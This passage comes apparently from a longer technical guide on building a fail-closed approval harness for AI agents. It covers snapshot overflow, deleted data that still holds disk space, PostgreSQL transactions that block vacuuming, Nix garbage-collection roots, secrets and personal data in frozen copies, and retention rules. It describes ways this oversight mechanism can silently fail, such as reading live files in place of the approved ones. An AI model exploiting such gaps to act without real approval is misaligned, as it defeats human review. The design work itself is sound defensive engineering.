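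A program that reads a failed snapshot normally gets an error, but it can also end up reading the wrong files. A system log in Red Hat's *Request for automatic umount of full snapshots* shows LVM's monitoring software unmounting a snapshot in the same second that Linux invalidates it. If the harness had mounted the snapshot over the live project's directory, the live files would reappear there, and the script could read the public server's address without an error.

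To fail closed, the harness should:

1. Watch how full each store is, and at 80%, for example, stop showing new prompts and enlarge the store.
2. After approval, confirm that the snapshot is still valid and mounted. Red Hat's *Why do I get I/O errors when my LVM snapshot reaches 100%* shows that LVM marks an invalid one with the letter I.
3. Copy the files out of the snapshot, check their hashes against the approval record, and run the action from this copy.
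4. Cancel the request if any of these steps fails.

Kergon (2011), in *lvm hangup on snapshot overflow*, similarly advises monitoring snapshots and stepping in before they are full. Copying the files first also protects a long action, because the snapshot could otherwise fill up while `build.py` is running.

#### Deleted files that still take up space

Deleting files from a full disk may free little or no space if a snapshot still refers to them. Lenovo's *How deleting protected files can lead to less file space than expected* gives the example of a full 3 GB volume with another 1 GB reserved for snapshots, half of it in use. If someone deletes every file while snapshots still refer to them, 0.5 GB of the old data counts against the unused part of the reserve and the other 2.5 GB stays in the main volume, so the deletion frees only 0.5 GB.

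Deleting a snapshot may not help either. Oracle's *Disk Space Accounting for ZFS Snapshots* explains that the space ZFS lists for a snapshot includes only data that no other snapshot shares. In the example with one shared project, all 50 snapshots hold the same 20 MB, so ZFS lists almost nothing for each. Deleting 49 of them frees almost no space, and the last one then appears to use the full 20 MB. The harness should therefore use the total for all snapshots to decide how many to delete.

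Deleting the last snapshot that holds the data frees the space quickly. In *How ZFS Snapshots Really Work*, Ahrens estimates that a disk performing 200 operations a second could free about 1,500 MB a second, or 4 GiB in about three seconds.

Some storage systems automatically delete snapshots to free space. Oracle's *Understanding Snapshots* warns against doing this silently, because one faulty program that keeps rewriting data can destroy every earlier snapshot. An agent that does the same could cancel other people's requests. The harness should give each agent a storage limit and refuse to capture new requests when free space runs low. If it must delete an old snapshot, it should first mark the corresponding request as expired so that nobody can approve it.

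### Database snapshots that hold back clean-up

Suppose `build.py` reads product prices from a PostgreSQL database. The harness could start a transaction at 14:00 and keep it open so that the action reads the prices as they were then.

PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming* explains why this takes up storage. When a program updates or deletes a row, the database keeps the old version as long as another transaction might read it. A command called VACUUM later makes the space available for new rows. While the harness's transaction is open, VACUUM can't remove any old version that the transaction might read, even in tables unrelated to prices.

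The extra disk use can outlast the wait. Once the transaction ends, VACUUM can make the space reusable, but it usually doesn't return it to the operating system. VACUUM FULL does, but it blocks all other use of the table while it writes a new copy.

A forgotten approval request that holds a transaction open could eventually stop all changes to the database. PostgreSQL numbers the transactions that change data, and it has to clean up old rows at least once every two billion of them. AWS warns that an idle open transaction can prevent this cleanup. At 1,000 of these transactions a second, the database would reach the limit in about 23 days and then refuse further changes.

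postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout* describes a setting that ends a session if it stays idle in an open transaction for too long. The setting is off by default, so an administrator has to choose a limit. If PostgreSQL ends the session at 14:15, the harness should cancel the request. It could easily open a new transaction at 14:20, but that would read the current prices instead of the approved ones.

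A better method is to run the price query at 14:00, save the result as a frozen file, and close the transaction immediately. This works whenever the harness can identify in advance which data the action will need.

### Garbage collection before the action runs

A content-addressed store also needs regular cleaning. Nix's garbage collector deletes every item it can't reach from a list of starting points called roots. If no root leads to the frozen `config.json`, the collector can delete it while the reviewer is reading the prompt.

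To prevent this, the harness can register the frozen project as a root. Nix then creates a link to the project at a location the harness chooses and records that location. After the harness deletes the link, the collector may delete the project.

Moving the link also removes the protection, because Nix's record still points to the old location. Suppose the harness keeps these links in a folder called `pending` and moves each one to `approved` when the reviewer answers. The frozen files would lose their protection at 14:20, just before the script uses them.

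The harness should register the root, confirm that every file is in the store, and only then show the prompt. It should keep the link where the agent can't delete it. If a file is missing at 14:20 and no copy with the same hash exists elsewhere, the harness must not run the action.

Incremental copies need an additional rule for deletion, because a later copy may depend on data in an earlier one. DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues, keeps a saved memory image until no checkpoint still in use depends on it. An approval system should likewise check that no later request depends on an expired request's files before deleting them.

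### Passwords and personal data in frozen copies

Suppose `config.json` also contains a password, and at 14:05 the colleague notices it and deletes it from the live file. The 14:00 snapshot still contains the password, as does every other snapshot the harness took while it was in the file.

The colleague should change the password on the system that accepts it, since they may not find every copy. If `deploy.sh` uses the old password at 14:20, the upload will correctly fail. The team can avoid the problem by putting only the password's name in `config.json` and having the harness fetch the current value when the action runs. The approval record shouldn't include an ordinary hash of a short password, because someone could recover the password by hashing millions of guesses until one matched.

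A project may also contain customer records, perhaps as test data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some cases. Nobody can remove one file from a read-only ZFS snapshot, so the harness would have to delete the whole snapshot and withdraw every request that depends on it. With a content-addressed store, the harness can delete only the affected file. The approval record still contains that file's hash, and the other files' hashes remain valid. Any pending request that includes the deleted file then fails closed.

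However, the team may need the frozen files as evidence if a deployment goes wrong. They can use a hash to confirm that a file is the right one, but they can't reconstruct the file from the hash.

Wu and colleagues designed Caper to keep very little. It deletes each snapshot after the decision, and when it finds a credential in a command's output, it records only the type of credential. That suits routine commands, but a team will probably want more evidence for a deployment and could keep the decision, all the hashes, and the contents of files that had changed since the last reviewed version.

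Encrypting each request's files with a separate key makes them easier to delete, because deleting the key makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. But the same file encrypts to different bytes under each key, so the store can no longer keep one copy for several requests, and 50 requests would again take up 215 GB. The harness should therefore use separate keys only for files that are likely to contain personal data.

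### When to delete frozen files

The periods in this table are starting points, and a team's legal duties may require different ones.

| Situation | Frozen files | Approval record |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers within 24 hours | Delete | Keep the request and hashes, marked as expired |
| Someone refuses or withdraws the request | Delete within an hour | Keep the decision and hashes |
| A routine command finishes | Delete | Keep the decision and hashes |
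| A deployment finishes | Keep changed files for 30 days | Keep the decision and hashes |
| The team is investigating an incident | Keep what the investigation needs until a named person closes it | Keep everything |
| Someone finds a password or has to erase personal data | Delete the affected files and cancel requests that need them | Remove any hash that could reveal a short secret |

If approval waits resembled those in *TraceLab*, a 24-hour limit would end fewer than 1% of requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses tested let approval requests wait indefinitely.

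A team that uses write-once storage can put the decisions and hashes there, and keep the files themselves in storage that it can erase.

When a request expires, the harness should mark it as expired before deleting anything, and reject any later answer. It should also tell the agent that nobody answered. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a case in which a program cancelled an open request while shutting down, and the agent interpreted this as a refusal by the user.

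An approval may arrive at the same moment as the deadline. The harness should change the request's status in a single step, so that it can't be both approved and expired. If the approval comes first, the clean-up must not delete the frozen files until the action finishes, because `build.py` may load a module three minutes into its run.
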